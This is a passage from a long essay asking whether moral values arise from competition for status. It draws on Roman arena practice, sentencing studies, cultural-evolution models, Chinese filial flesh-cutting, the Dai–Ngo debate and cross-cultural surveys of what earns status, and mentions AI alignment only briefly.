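A century later Seneca went to a midday show expecting light entertainment and saw men without armour killing each other. In his seventh letter to Lucilius, he imagines someone telling him that one of the victims was a robber and a murderer. He grants that the man deserved to suffer, but asks what the spectator has done to deserve to watch. His main complaint is that the crowd made him crueller. In letter 95 he objects more directly to the killing, though not to all executions. He writes that people now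 kill human beings, who should be sacred to one another, for fun.

Seneca also told his readers that their slaves were human beings like themselves. Romans who accepted this already had a reason to object when slaves died for their amusement.

Other things besides the victims' low standing could have made the shows acceptable. Many spectators probably thought they were watching justice, and the authorities wanted the punishments to frighten other criminals. Cicero's remark about training suggests that the shows also helped prepare citizens to face death, which a military state needed them to do. Violence may also have a more general appeal. The historian Garrett Fagan, in *The Lure of the Arena*, compares Roman crowds with those at violent spectacles elsewhere and argues that the attraction was not peculiar to Rome. Large London crowds later watched hangings at Tyburn, including that of an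 earl in 1760, so a victim doesn't need to be of low rank to draw spectators.

### Why did Roman courts punish the poor more harshly?

Rank helped decide who ended up in the arena. By the second century AD, Roman courts distinguished between *honestiores* (including senators, town councillors and army veterans) and *humiliores* (most other free people). The jurist Marcian wrote that courts usually exiled murderers of higher rank to an island and threw those of lower rank to the beasts. The emperor Hadrian forbade the execution of town councillors unless they had killed a parent.

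The victim's rank mattered too. In his legal textbook, Gaius explained that an insult or assault was more serious if a humble person committed it against a senator. Anyone who wrongfully killed another man's slave owed the owner the slave's highest value in the past year, and the same rule applied to cattle. Property explains this rule at least as well as status does, but it doesn't explain a recent imperial decision Gaius also mentions, which made owners liable for killing their own slaves without good reason.

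Some Romans defended harsh treatment of slaves as a matter of public order. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the city prefect, and by custom all 400 slaves in his house had to die. Tacitus gives a speech in which a senator admitted that innocent people would suffer but argued that the example would protect everyone else. A crowd gathered to prevent the executions, and Nero had to line the route with soldiers. Many ordinary Romans evidently disapproved, so the custom is better evidence of slave owners' power than of Roman values in general.

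Unequal penalties can also be an attempt to make punishment hurt equally. Exile took away a senator's career and often his estates, while a labourer had neither to lose. This might justify giving the labourer a different punishment, but hardly one as cruel as being killed by a bear.

Elsewhere, high rank sometimes made the penalty heavier. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Indian text, makes a Brahmin, from the highest of its four classes, eight times as guilty of theft as a Shudra, from the lowest, on the grounds that the Brahmin understands the offence. The text also prescribes savage punishments for a Shudra who insults a Brahmin, so it was not egalitarian.

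### How typical are these cases?

Blood sports, the arena and Roman sentencing are convenient examples because their double standards are obvious, but that also means they can't show how often status leads people to excuse cruelty. There are counterexamples too. An earl was hanged in 1760 for murdering his own steward. History Today's *No Compassion for 'The Brute Creation'* describes English travellers of the late eighteenth century who were sickened by bullfights in Spain and Portugal. Plenty of English gentlemen hunted at home, so familiarity with a national custom may have mattered more than rank.

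A fairer test would choose societies and acts of cruelty at random, and record the rank of everyone involved before finding out how people judged those acts. The surviving evidence would still be unrepresentative. Most Romans left no record of what they thought of the arena, and the comments we have come mainly from men who were rich enough to sponsor a show or knew others who were.

### What happens when experimenters change the status?

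Experiments can keep the crime the same and change only the people involved. In a typical study, participants read about a crime and recommend a sentence. Kłusek (2024), in *Status and Moral Education*, describes one, by Nahmias and Aharoni, about a robbery. Participants gave longer sentences if the robber had planned the crime or had a criminal record, and shorter ones if he apologised. Rank could therefore affect a sentence indirectly, by changing what participants assume about planning or remorse.

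In a 1969 study by the psychologists David Landy and Elliot Aronson, participants read about a driver who had negligently killed a man. They tended to recommend a longer sentence when the victim was a respected, public-spirited businessman than when he was a gangster. This fits step 1, but the two victims differed in character as well as social status. Comparing an honest banker with an honest cleaner would have been more informative.

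High status can also count against an offender. Alison Fragale and her colleagues reported in 2009 that people recommended harsher punishment for a high-status wrongdoer than for a low-status one, and thought the high-status person had acted more intentionally. This resembles the reasoning about theft in the *Laws of Manu*, where people in high positions should know better. If participants reasoned the same way, they were using status as a clue to what the offender knew or intended.

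The status of the person judging also matters. Hannah Riley Bowles and Michele Gelfand found in 2010 that people of higher status were more lenient towards workplace misconduct when the offender also had high status. This suggests that studies of offenders' status may disagree partly because only some recruited participants who identified with the powerful.

Kłusek offers a reason why standing would affect punishment. He argues that ordinary intuitions partly fit the theory of the philosopher Jean Hampton, who thought that a wrongdoer treats the victim as worth less than himself, and that punishment counters this by bringing the offender down and raising the victim up. Hampton believed that all people have equal worth, so her theory gives no reason to value a senator's life above a slave's. But people who confuse worth with rank could share her wish to vindicate victims and still demand a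 far harsher punishment when the victim is a senator.

Something like this may happen in real courts. David Baldus and his colleagues studied more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia from the 1970s. After allowing for many other features of the cases, they found that the odds of a death sentence were about four times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black. Race is not the same as status, but white people had much higher status in Georgia at the time. The gap was widest in moderately shocking cases, where prosecutors and jurors had the most discretion.

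## How can competition for status create a moral value?

The jurors in Georgia already believed that murder was wrong, and the victim's race seems to have affected only how severely they punished it. Competition for status may also give people a value they would not otherwise have had. This could happen because people copy those they admire, or because they make large sacrifices to look virtuous. It could also happen through a runaway process, in which admiration for a trait and display of it push each other to extremes.

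### Copying people with prestige

In an influential 2001 paper, *The evolution of prestige*, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that natural selection favoured people who could work out which members of their group were most successful and copy them. A young man who copies the best hunter saves years of trial and error. But he has to get close enough to watch, so he flatters the hunter, runs errands for him and gives way to him in arguments. Other people take this deference as a sign of whom to copy, so the hunter gains prestige even among people who have never seen him hunt.

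The learner can't easily tell whether the hunter succeeds because of his arrows, his patience or the prayer he says before setting out. Copying everything he does takes little effort and usually works well enough, so the prayer spreads too, and so may the hunter's opinion that it is shameful to refuse meat to a cousin. In Fijian villages, people prefer to learn about fishing, yams and medicinal plants from those they think knowledgeable, and a good reputation in one of these fields also attracts learners in the others.

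*Model 4*, Alex Mesoudi's tutorial on simulating cultural change, shows how a useless habit can spread when people copy it along with a useful one. In a simulated population of 10,000, 1 per cent of people have a useful habit that makes them 10 per cent more successful. Nearly all of them also have a useless habit, which is rare among everyone else. Each new generation prefers to copy successful people and picks up both habits together. After 150 generations, almost everyone has both. The useless habit rises and falls at random if Mesoudi removes the initial link between the two, and neither habit spreads if he removes the useful one's advantage.

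Even a harmful habit could spread in this way if its harm were smaller than the useful habit's benefit. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a possible modern case. The values that bring prestige and wealth today may also lead people to have fewer children, yet others adopt these values because they imitate prestigious people. Having fewer children is harmful here only in the evolutionary sense, and parents of small families may be quite happy with the result.

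Copying explains how a habit spreads better than it explains how the habit becomes a moral value, since a boy can say the hunter's prayer without thinking it wrong to skip it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that, since early in human history, people have passed on norms by rewarding behaviour with approval and punishing it with disapproval. But the paper counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm. For the prayer to become a moral value, the boy must also come to believe that people ought to say it, perhaps because he sees adults get angry with those who don't.

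These theories mostly concern voluntary imitation, but dominance can also create a value. A conquered people may adopt their rulers' religion to avoid punishment, and their grandchildren may sincerely believe in it, even if nobody admired the conquerors.

Copying can also spread conduct that most readers would defend. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, modelled when copying prestigious leaders would make groups more cooperative. If a respected man contributes first to a shared project and others copy him, his contribution brings in theirs, so he has more reason to contribute than an obscure man would.

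### Paying to look virtuous

Anyone can claim to care about the poor, so a person who wants others to believe it needs better evidence, such as a large gift. Suppose the gift earns the giver standing worth 10 units to him. Giving up the money is a loss of 14 units to an indifferent man, but only 6 to a devoted man, because he is glad to see the money help. Only the devoted man gives, so onlookers can reasonably take the gift as a sign of devotion.

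Now suppose people come to admire donors more, so that the standing is worth 16. The indifferent man gives too, and onlookers can no longer tell him from the devoted donor. A gift twice as large would separate them again, because it would cost him 28 and the devoted donor only 12. As devoted people start to give more, onlookers expect more of a good person. Children who grow up hearing only the larger gift praised may come to see this way of advertising a virtue as a moral duty.

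In *The Status Game* (2021), the journalist Will Storr argues that display is central to morality because people use moral behaviour to gain status. He thinks this is good, since the reward persuades them to help others. As evidence he cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. But living donors usually give a kidney to a relative or friend, who would almost certainly learn who the donor was. The figure would be stronger evidence if it covered only people who gave to strangers and could choose whether to reveal their names.

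### When standards rise along with display

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) modelled what happens when people copy a successful person's standards as well as his behaviour. Mesoudi gives the example of a tattooed footballer. A fan who copies only the tattoos ends up looking like the footballer, but a fan who also copies the footballer's liking for tattoos will admire people with even more of them, and may copy those people next. Biologists have offered a similar explanation for the peacock's tail, in which long tails and the preference for them are inherited together.

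Boyd and Richerson give a possible real example from the Micronesian island of Pohnpei, where men gained prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts. At first, a big yam was presumably good evidence that a man was a skilled farmer. Once men competed over size itself, they put far more work into a single yam than its value as food could justify.

A simplified version, which is not Boyd and Richerson's own model, shows the logic. Let *d* be the amount of some virtue that people display on average, and *p* the amount they most admire. In each round, both change:

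- new *d* = *d* + *a*(*p* − *d*)
- new *p* = *p* + *b*(*p* − *d*)

Here *a* measures how fast people move their behaviour towards what others admire, and *b* measures how fast the standard moves away from ordinary behaviour, which it does because the people everyone copies also have the most demanding tastes. The figures below use *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, starting from *d* = 0 and *p* = 2.

| Round | Display *d* | Admired level *p* | Gap |
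|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.08 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 3.46 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 4.68 | 0.21 |

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 + *b* − *a*, which is 0.8 here, so the gap shrinks and both numbers settle at 5. People who began by admiring a level of 2 end up practising and admiring a level two and a half times as high. If they begin at *p* = −2 instead, both numbers settle at −5. If positive numbers stand for plain dress and negative numbers for finery, two societies with slightly different tastes could end up far apart, one admiring very plain dress and the other very fine dress.

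The result depends heavily on *b*. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.45 increases the final level from 5 to 20. If *b* exceeds *a*, the gap in the equations grows every round without limit. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, for example, it goes from 2 to more than 12 in ten rounds. Real people would eventually run out of money or health, which would stop the process.

With a small change to the equations, the outcome no longer depends on where a society starts. Suppose people have a lasting reason to prefer a level of 1, such as comfort, and in each round this also moves *p* a tenth of the way towards 1. With the original *a* and *b*, the society that began by admiring plain dress and the one that began by admiring finery now both end at 1. So a runaway process makes a value culturally contingent only if nothing else steadily pulls people's standards in one direction. Human sympathy or good arguments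 might provide such a pull for moral values, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they do.

### Wei Dai's "Morality is Scary"

Wei Dai, who questioned Carlsmith about the ghost's desire for status, set out a general view of this kind in a 2021 post called *Morality is Scary*. He used Carlsmith's ghost as an example of people who suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to reason their way to something better. Dai thought many AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, assume most people are like this. He thought only a small fraction are, and that Storr's book describes the rest.

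Storr calls morality "a dream we weave around a status game". He allows evolution only a small role, because the instincts it gave people, to seem virtuous and to favour their own group, are too vague to settle what counts as virtue. In his account, each group settles that through its own competition for status, and its members experience the result as plain fact.

Dai concluded that an AI that faithfully served people's values might still produce a terrible future. In the comments on his post, he imagined people asking such an AI to make them more moral, when part of what they meant was having fewer doubts about their existing morality. Another commenter pointed out that moral philosophers compete for status too, and Dai agreed.

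The same commenter made a more damaging objection, that people's values are largely genetic and hard to change, and that competition determines only which values they pretend to have. If that is right, status creates hypocrisy but doesn't change the underlying values. Private behaviour is some evidence of whether a person is pretending. Someone who only pretends to value fasting should eat when he is alone and sure that nobody will find out.

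Dai's later description of the process closely resembles the runaway model. He wrote that some random or historically contingent part of human motivation becomes the focus of competition, which magnifies it, sometimes absurdly. To the people involved, this feels like moral progress. His example was filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, in China. He said that it grew increasingly extreme until people treated someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent as a moral model.

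### Did filial piety run away?

The practice was real, and Chinese writers recorded many sons, daughters and daughters-in-law who did it. They called it *gegu*, "cutting the thigh". An official history of the Tang dynasty, completed in 1060, traces the practice's popularity to an eighth-century book of remedies that recommended human flesh for wasting illness. The state sometimes rewarded it. The essayist Han Yu, who died in 824, described a man whose family the state publicly honoured and exempted from taxes to encourage others to follow his example.

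Jimmy Yu finds evidence of display in *Sanctity and Self-Inflicted Violence in Chinese Religions, 1500–1700* (2012), arguing that such acts were public, followed a familiar script and expressed what the culture expected. But people also had other motives. A daughter who believed that the broth would work had a reason to make it even if nobody learned of it. Chün-fang Yü, in *Kuan-yin* (2001), connects the practice with the Buddhist legend of Princess Miaoshan, who gave her eyes and arms to cure her father.

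The history also fits a steady escalation less well than Dai suggests. Long before the book of remedies, people told the story of Guo Ju, who prepared to bury his small son alive so that his mother would have enough food. Flesh-cutting always had critics who valued filial piety just as highly. The *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that filial piety begins with not injuring the body one's parents gave. Han Yu asked why the ancient sages had not cut themselves if it was right to do so.

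The government eventually tried to take the reward away. A man called Jiang Bo'er had cut flesh from his side for his sick mother. When that failed, he vowed to sacrifice his three-year-old son if she recovered, and he kept the vow. In 1394 the emperor had him beaten and exiled. Officials then ruled that desperate people could still cut their flesh, but that the state would no longer honour them for it. People went on doing it for centuries, either because their neighbours' admiration was enough or because many of them had never done it for honour. So Dai is right that a widely shared value led to an extreme practice that many people admired, but the record does not show that competition for status was the main cause.

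### Do such extremes hide coercion?

In a discussion with Dai, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that extreme morality usually involves some part of a person, or of a society, overriding the rest. He described the mind as a group of "subagents" with different aims. In someone who cuts off their own flesh, one subagent has taken control from others that would rather keep the body whole. In a society, people may follow each other into a position more extreme than any of them would have chosen alone. Ngo expected values to drift less if fear motivated people less and their subagents cooperated more.

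Dai doubted that fear or coercion has much to do with why people adopt an extreme morality. He said they often feel no inner conflict and go along wholeheartedly because they think they are being good. If one must describe a person as made up of subagents, he added, the subagents seem to have agreed that any of them may take over when this would bring the whole person power or status.

Ngo thought this was false. He compared Dai to a dictator who forces people to attend parades and then cites their cheering as proof that the country is united. He also argued that the agreement Dai described would be a very bad way to organise a mind, because a subagent could seize power just by lying about its intentions. Someone whose mind seems to work this way is probably deceiving himself about what controls his behaviour.

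Without some independent sign of the hidden conflict, no evidence could count against Ngo's view. One sign would be that people abandon the practice quickly once they can do so without losing standing. Foot-binding in China fits this well. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families bound their daughters' feet because the girls could not otherwise marry well. Reformers persuaded groups of families to promise together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A custom that had lasted for centuries collapsed within about a generation. Many parents had evidently been willing to stop, but only if other families stopped too.

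Flesh-cutting is harder to interpret. It continued after official honours ended, which supports Dai. But a young wife living with her husband's parents had little power to ignore what people expected of a good daughter-in-law, and most of the surviving accounts come from admirers who had no reason to record her doubts.

Dai and Ngo could both cite a case in Storr's book. The writer Arthur Koestler, who belonged to the Communist Party from 1931 to 1938, later described the convert's rapture and inner peace, which is what Dai would expect. But he added that the convert occasionally fears losing his faith, which is closer to what Ngo would expect.

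### Why would anyone sincerely want what their idols want?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain produces social motives, has proposed a mechanism that would make status-dependent values sincere. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he argues that people have an innate drive, which he calls "Approval Reward", that makes them feel good when friends and idols think well of them and bad when they don't. Imagining the approval also brings a little of the pleasure, and Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this thousands of times a day without noticing.

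This would explain why people are selective about whose norms they adopt. Byrnes remarks that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds, whose approval they want, and ignore 40-year-olds. It would also explain why people follow norms when alone, since they still imagine an audience. Private fasting would then be poor evidence that a person's devotion had nothing to do with status.

The drive also affects which desires people regard as their own. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, he will probably think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a bad habit. If they admire readers instead, he will probably think the reverse. Byrnes thinks this happens because people tend to picture how they look to others when they think about themselves, so the desires that others admire feel better to have.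 People then try to strengthen those desires through willpower.

If Byrnes is right, asking people which of their desires they endorse won't filter out the influence of status, because status has already helped shape what they endorse. Unlike Carlsmith's Betty, the man who walks might learn that his wish came from his friends' approval and still want to be a walker.

In an earlier post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes suggested that liking can also spread by association, so that a girl who adores Alice comes to like skateboarding because Alice skateboards. He withdrew this in May 2025, and now thinks the girl's brain would soon learn that watching Alice skateboard is exciting but doing it herself is not. He still thinks liking can spread through approval, as when the girl skateboards because she imagines Alice being impressed.

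One reader asked how approval could explain why people punish others for breaking harmless norms, such as rules of fashion. Punishing someone earns approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of the punisher's values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when one sister wants pizza and the other demands sushi. Everyone learns from this that anger at a person usually means dislike of what they are doing. After that, someone can show a person she admires that she loves honesty, or baggy jeans, by getting angry at people who don't.

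Byrnes presents much of this as speculation, and the brain circuit he proposes is still hypothetical. In *The Situated Durability of Values*, Hitlin and Civettini (2017) tested the effect of status more directly by measuring people's values before and after a competition the researchers had rigged. Success tended to raise people's ratings of all the values, and failure tended to lower them. Status therefore seems to have affected how strongly people affirmed their values, with no sign that it replaced one value with another. Hitlin and Civettini call the study exploratory.

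### Running history more than once

Researchers can't replay Chinese history, but they can start several groups from the same point, keep them apart, and see whether they end up with the same opinions.

In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

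Seeing other people's choices made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. It also made success harder to predict. One song ranked 26th among participants who chose independently, but first in one group that could see its members' choices and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. BloombergQuint's *What Caused Donald Trump* explains that a few early listeners could determine whether a song succeeded, and Watts has since argued that people are often wrong to credit success to merit or deep cultural forces.

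Merit still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts inverted the chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Some of the falsely promoted songs stayed popular, but the best songs gradually climbed back. This resembles the change to the runaway model that gave people a lasting reason to prefer one level. A misleading start had less lasting effect where listeners had a clear preference of their own.

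Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the method to political opinions in two experiments with 4,581 people. Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with statements about unfamiliar political and cultural issues, such as whether to use AI software to detect blackmail in emails. Participants in some worlds could see which party's supporters had agreed more so far, while those in the control group could not.

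The parties disagreed much more when people could see this information, but the side each party took was hard to predict. Republicans favoured some positions in one world that Democrats favoured in another. Someone who saw only one world could easily have invented a deep reason why conservatives were bound to hold those positions.

These results support the claim that a group's opinions can be culturally contingent even when its members disagree strongly with outsiders. They bear less directly on moral values. Macy and colleagues deliberately used issues on which people had no settled party line, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds. By contrast, people have usually heard about cruelty and fairness since childhood and have felt some of the harm themselves. The participants may also have been siding with their own party rather than copying anyone they admired. Finally, no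 world lasted long enough for standards to rise from one generation to the next, as the runaway process requires.

Abortion illustrates the difference between chance deciding which party holds a value and chance creating the value. In the early 1970s, American Republicans were at least as likely as Democrats to support legal abortion, and the parties adopted their present positions later. An early push might have led each party to take the opposite position, as in the experiments. But people already cared about unborn children and about women's freedom before either party took up the issue, so chance in how the parties took sides would not explain where those concerns came from.

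## Do different cultures admire different things?

Salganik's music experiment and the study of party opinions showed that chance can lead groups that start out alike to different choices, and whole societies have had thousands of years to drift apart. If what earns status is mostly accidental, as step 2 of the argument suggests, people in Japan, Zimbabwe and Brazil should by now admire very different things. Psychologists have tested this by asking people in many countries what raises or lowers a person's standing, and anthropologists by searching old field reports for moral judgements. Both found much more agreement than we would expect from step 2, although much of it concerns very general qualities.

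### What raises and lowers status?

The largest survey of this kind is by Buss, Durkee and colleagues, in *Human Status Criteria* (2020). In 14 countries, 2,751 people rated up to 240 acts, traits and events from −4 to +4, according to how much each would lower or raise someone's "status and reputation" among peers. These are some of the strongest effects, averaged across the countries:

| Raises status | Score | Lowers status | Score |
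|---|---|---|---|
| Being a trusted group member | 3.05 | Being known as a thief | −3.30 |
| Being intelligent | 2.96 | Being unclean or dirty | −2.96 |
| Getting into a prestigious university | 2.95 | Being stupid | −2.71 |
| Always being honest | 2.68 | Having bad manners | −2.62 |
| Being kind | 2.59 | Making racist remarks | −2.61 |
| Being brave in the face of danger | 2.56 | Being mean or nasty to others | −2.53 |

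Honesty and kindness score about as high here as a well-paid job, which got 2.64. This counts against the claim in Step 2 that what earns status varies for reasons unrelated to moral worth. The word "reputation" may have encouraged moral answers, since being known as a thief is by definition bad for one's reputation. But when the researchers asked one group of Americans only about status and another only about reputation, the two groups gave very similar ratings.

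*Pride and shame* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2019) used the same data to calculate the correlation between each pair of countries' average ratings. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. For men's status, the correlations averaged 0.89 and ranged from 0.79, between Germany and a group of Roma adults from Romania, to 0.98, between the United States and its territory Guam. The figures for women's status were almost the same.

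These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the list mixes obviously good things with obviously bad ones. Suppose half the items score anywhere from 0 to 3 and the other half anywhere from 0 to −3. Two countries that agreed only on which half each item belonged to would still have a correlation of 0.75. The lowest actual correlation is barely above that, but the average is well above it, so most of the countries also largely agreed on which good things matter most.

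Two countries can disagree sharply about particular items even if their scores have a correlation of 0.9. With scores spread out as in this example, about a dozen of the 240 items would typically differ by more than a point and a half. A Roman and a modern Italian might agree about honesty, courage and theft but disagree completely about gladiators, without much effect on the correlation.

Buss and colleagues concentrated on differences between the sexes and wrote little about which items divided the countries. Among the 30 items with the strongest effects, opinions varied most about people who can't control their sexual behaviour when drunk. But that variation includes disagreement within countries as well as between them.

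The choice of items also favoured agreement. American students suggested most of them, and researchers elsewhere later added more. A Chinese colleague, for example, pointed out that having a son might raise status more than having a daughter. The survey therefore measures how far other countries share a mainly American list of concerns, and it could easily have missed things that matter a great deal in Eritrea but that no American student would think of.

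Most participants were students, with an average age of about 23, and students in different countries may be more alike than their grandparents were. The Roma adults, who were not students, generally gave answers that matched other countries' less closely. But the Brazilian participants were not students either, and their ratings of men's status correlated at 0.96 with the American ones. So the similarity between countries can't be due only to sampling students.

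Shared history is harder to rule out. Getting into a prestigious university ranked third among the events that raise a person's status, but a thousand years ago most of the world had no universities. Making racist remarks now damages a person's standing as much as bringing shame on their family does, though in 1900 it would have done a white American little harm in most company. The researchers collected their data between 1994 and 2011, by which time films, schools and international campaigns had spread many of the same ideas to all 14 countries.

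Wide agreement on a value also doesn't show that the value is good. On average across the countries studied, losing one's virginity before marriage lowered a woman's status but had almost no effect on a man's. Buss and colleagues describe such differences between the sexes as apparently universal. Many readers will think this one unjust, which is awkward for anyone who proposes to keep only universal values.

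### Does status follow benefits or threats?

If cultures agree about what earns status, it may be because people give status to those who can help them, or to those who can hurt them. To test these explanations, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (*Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, 2020) asked 425 other Americans what each of the 240 items suggested about a person. Separate groups rated the person's ability to benefit others, willingness to make sacrifices for them, ability to harm or punish them, and willingness to use aggression for selfish ends. The researchers then checked how well each rating predicted the status scores from the 14 countries.

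Each of the four ratings, taken separately, went with higher status. But the ratings overlap, since a good leader can both help people and punish them. When the researchers allowed for this overlap, the two kinds of benefit still strongly predicted status. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread) in either kind went with a rise of 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations in status. For the ability to harm, the figure was only 0.11 for men and was indistinguishable from zero for women. Willingness to use aggression had no reliable effect for either sex.

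This is good evidence that prestige depends on being useful, but weaker evidence about dominance, because a question about someone's reputation among peers hardly measures whether those peers would give in to that person's threats. To rate ability to benefit others, raters were also asked whether the person would be "an asset" or "a liability", which is close to asking whether the item is good or bad. Raters who simply thought well of honesty would have scored it highly on both questions.

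The result makes step 2 harder to defend, because benefiting people is closely related to moral worth. But people give status for benefits to themselves and their group, and providing those benefits may harm someone else. Durkee and colleagues suggest that aggression may still bring status when a coalition uses it against outsiders, because the coalition's members benefit. Magerius, the landowner who paid for a leopard hunt, gained status by giving the crowd what it enjoyed. A society could therefore admire benefactors, as every other society does, and still approve of the arena.

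### What are people proud of?

Another way to compare cultures is to look at what makes people proud, since people tend to feel proud of what they expect others to admire. Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues tested this in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (2017), using 25 descriptions, such as being trustworthy or having many unique skills. In each of 16 countries, some participants rated how positively they would view another person who fitted each description, while others rated how proud they would be if it fitted them. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers had answers from 1,348 people.

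The average correlation between two countries' ratings of other people was 0.90. Nearly all the descriptions were favourable, so the agreement can't come mainly from people telling good things from bad, as it might in the longer survey. Pride closely tracked the admiration felt by people in the same country (an average correlation of 0.82) and almost as closely tracked that felt by people in other countries (0.75).

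One description, of knocking out an opponent in a public fight, scored far below the others in several countries. The researchers suggest this may be because people there are used to living peacefully. Leaving out this description reduced the average correlation between pride and foreign admiration to 0.69, so some of the agreement came from a shared dislike of brawling. Agreement might have been lower if the sample had included societies where men must fight to defend their honour.

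Most participants were students, internet workers or people the researchers reached through social networks. All 16 countries have modern economies, and none of the samples represented people who live by hunting or herding.

Sznycer and colleagues then looked for disagreement between cultures. With advice from people who knew both the United States and India, they wrote new descriptions for the two countries, some of which they expected to cause more pride in one than in the other. Where the two countries admired different things, people's pride no longer followed what foreigners admired. This fits the theory that pride helps people earn the approval of those around them. It also shows that sufficiently specific examples can reveal cultural differences in admiration.

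### What does "found everywhere" mean?

Old field reports avoid some of these problems, because they describe many people who had never been to a university or seen a television. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent all the main regions of the world, for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
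- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- respecting superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting property

One theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory includes bravery and respect for superiors because rivals can settle a dispute without much bloodshed if the stronger one shows his strength and the weaker one gives way. These two virtues are therefore closely connected with status.

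Two researchers on Curry's team read 3,460 paragraphs, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They found 962 moral judgements, 961 of them favourable to the behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where, according to one report, people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Curry and colleagues interpret this as respect for property giving way to respect for dominance. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

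The researchers found evidence for an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, and for only one value in at least one society, so the study does not show that all 60 societies hold all seven. The missing values may well have existed without anyone writing them down. The study does establish that when a report contained a judgement about one of these behaviours, the judgement was almost always favourable.

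Coders could record disapproval, so the result was not inevitable. But they recorded only whether people approved or disapproved, not how strongly, or which value people put first when two conflicted. Condemning cowardice counted as approving of bravery, and a bare mention of "property rights" counted as approval. Coders also had no category for indifference, although the researchers later said they would have noticed it and had seen none.

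Very different moralities could fit the seven definitions. Respecting property meant not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who lived by raiding their neighbours could meet that definition. Respecting superiors included obeying a chief, whether he was wise or brutal. Romans could have met all seven definitions while still throwing prisoners to wild animals.

Concern for strangers is not one of the seven behaviours. The coders found plenty of praise for generosity but left it out because they often couldn't tell whether the giving was to relatives, friends or people in general. In the survey of 14 countries, doing work for charity was not among the 15 items that raised status most, and raters could have understood "being kind" as kindness to people they know. So these studies give concern for strangers the least support of the three test cases from the start, though it is the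 one most readers would defend.

In a later study, *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used software to search reports on 256 societies for words associated with the same seven values. They found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first result depended on an unusual choice of societies. But the two studies share an author, a theory and an archive, and counting words is an even cruder way to learn what people meant than reading paragraphs is.

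### Do people agree about what counts as brave?

In about AD 112 the Roman governor Pliny wrote to the emperor Trajan about Christians who refused to give up their faith when he threatened them with death. He thought their stubbornness alone deserved punishment. Other Christians honoured such people as heroes. Both sides admired courage, so a survey question about "being brave in the face of danger" would have recorded agreement. The word "generous" hides disagreement in the same way, since the crowd that praised Magerius for his generosity was thanking him for a show in which leopards were killed.

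The evidence suggests that people in most societies admire courage, skill, knowledge and usefulness to the group, but the practices that show these qualities vary much more. Buss and colleagues point out that one culture may admire a good hunter and another a doctor, because each provides something people need. Canadians may admire hockey players, and some Amazonian peoples may admire men who win chest-pounding duels. A runaway process could exaggerate such a practice, as it may have done with Pohnpei's giant yams, without changing the reason people admire it.

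This distinction is risky because any two cultures will agree if we describe their values vaguely enough. Everyone admires "doing well", but we can't tell from this what they would do. Buss and colleagues admit that choosing the right level of description is hard and that the problem may be only partly solvable.

We can test an explanation of why people admire something by checking whether it predicts what would make them stop. If the people of Pohnpei admired big yams as evidence of skill, they should lose interest in a man's yam when they learn that he bought it. If they still admired him, they must have valued the yam's size itself, or the wealth that paid for it. Similarly, if opera audiences admire difficult singing, they should think less of a soprano when they learn that she was miming to someone else's recording, even if the theatre is fashionable.

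### Can a value depend on status without being an accident?

Respect for superiors is the clearest example of a widespread status-dependent value. It is wrong for a soldier to interrupt his general, but not after the general retires. The approval changes with the man's rank, as the definition requires. Yet Curry and colleagues found this value in every region they studied. Any group whose members differ in strength or experience has some reason to develop it, because it saves them from fighting over every decision. If history started again, most societies would probably develop some form of it, although they might defer to different people, such as grandmothers instead of generals.

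A value can also be contingent without depending on status. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, what he would have to pay them to burn the bodies instead, and they cried out in horror. If the story is true, each group was attached to a custom it could easily not have had. But neither would have felt any better about the other's custom if a king had practised it. Children could have learned these customs at family funerals, from parents they loved, without anyone admiring a person of high rank.

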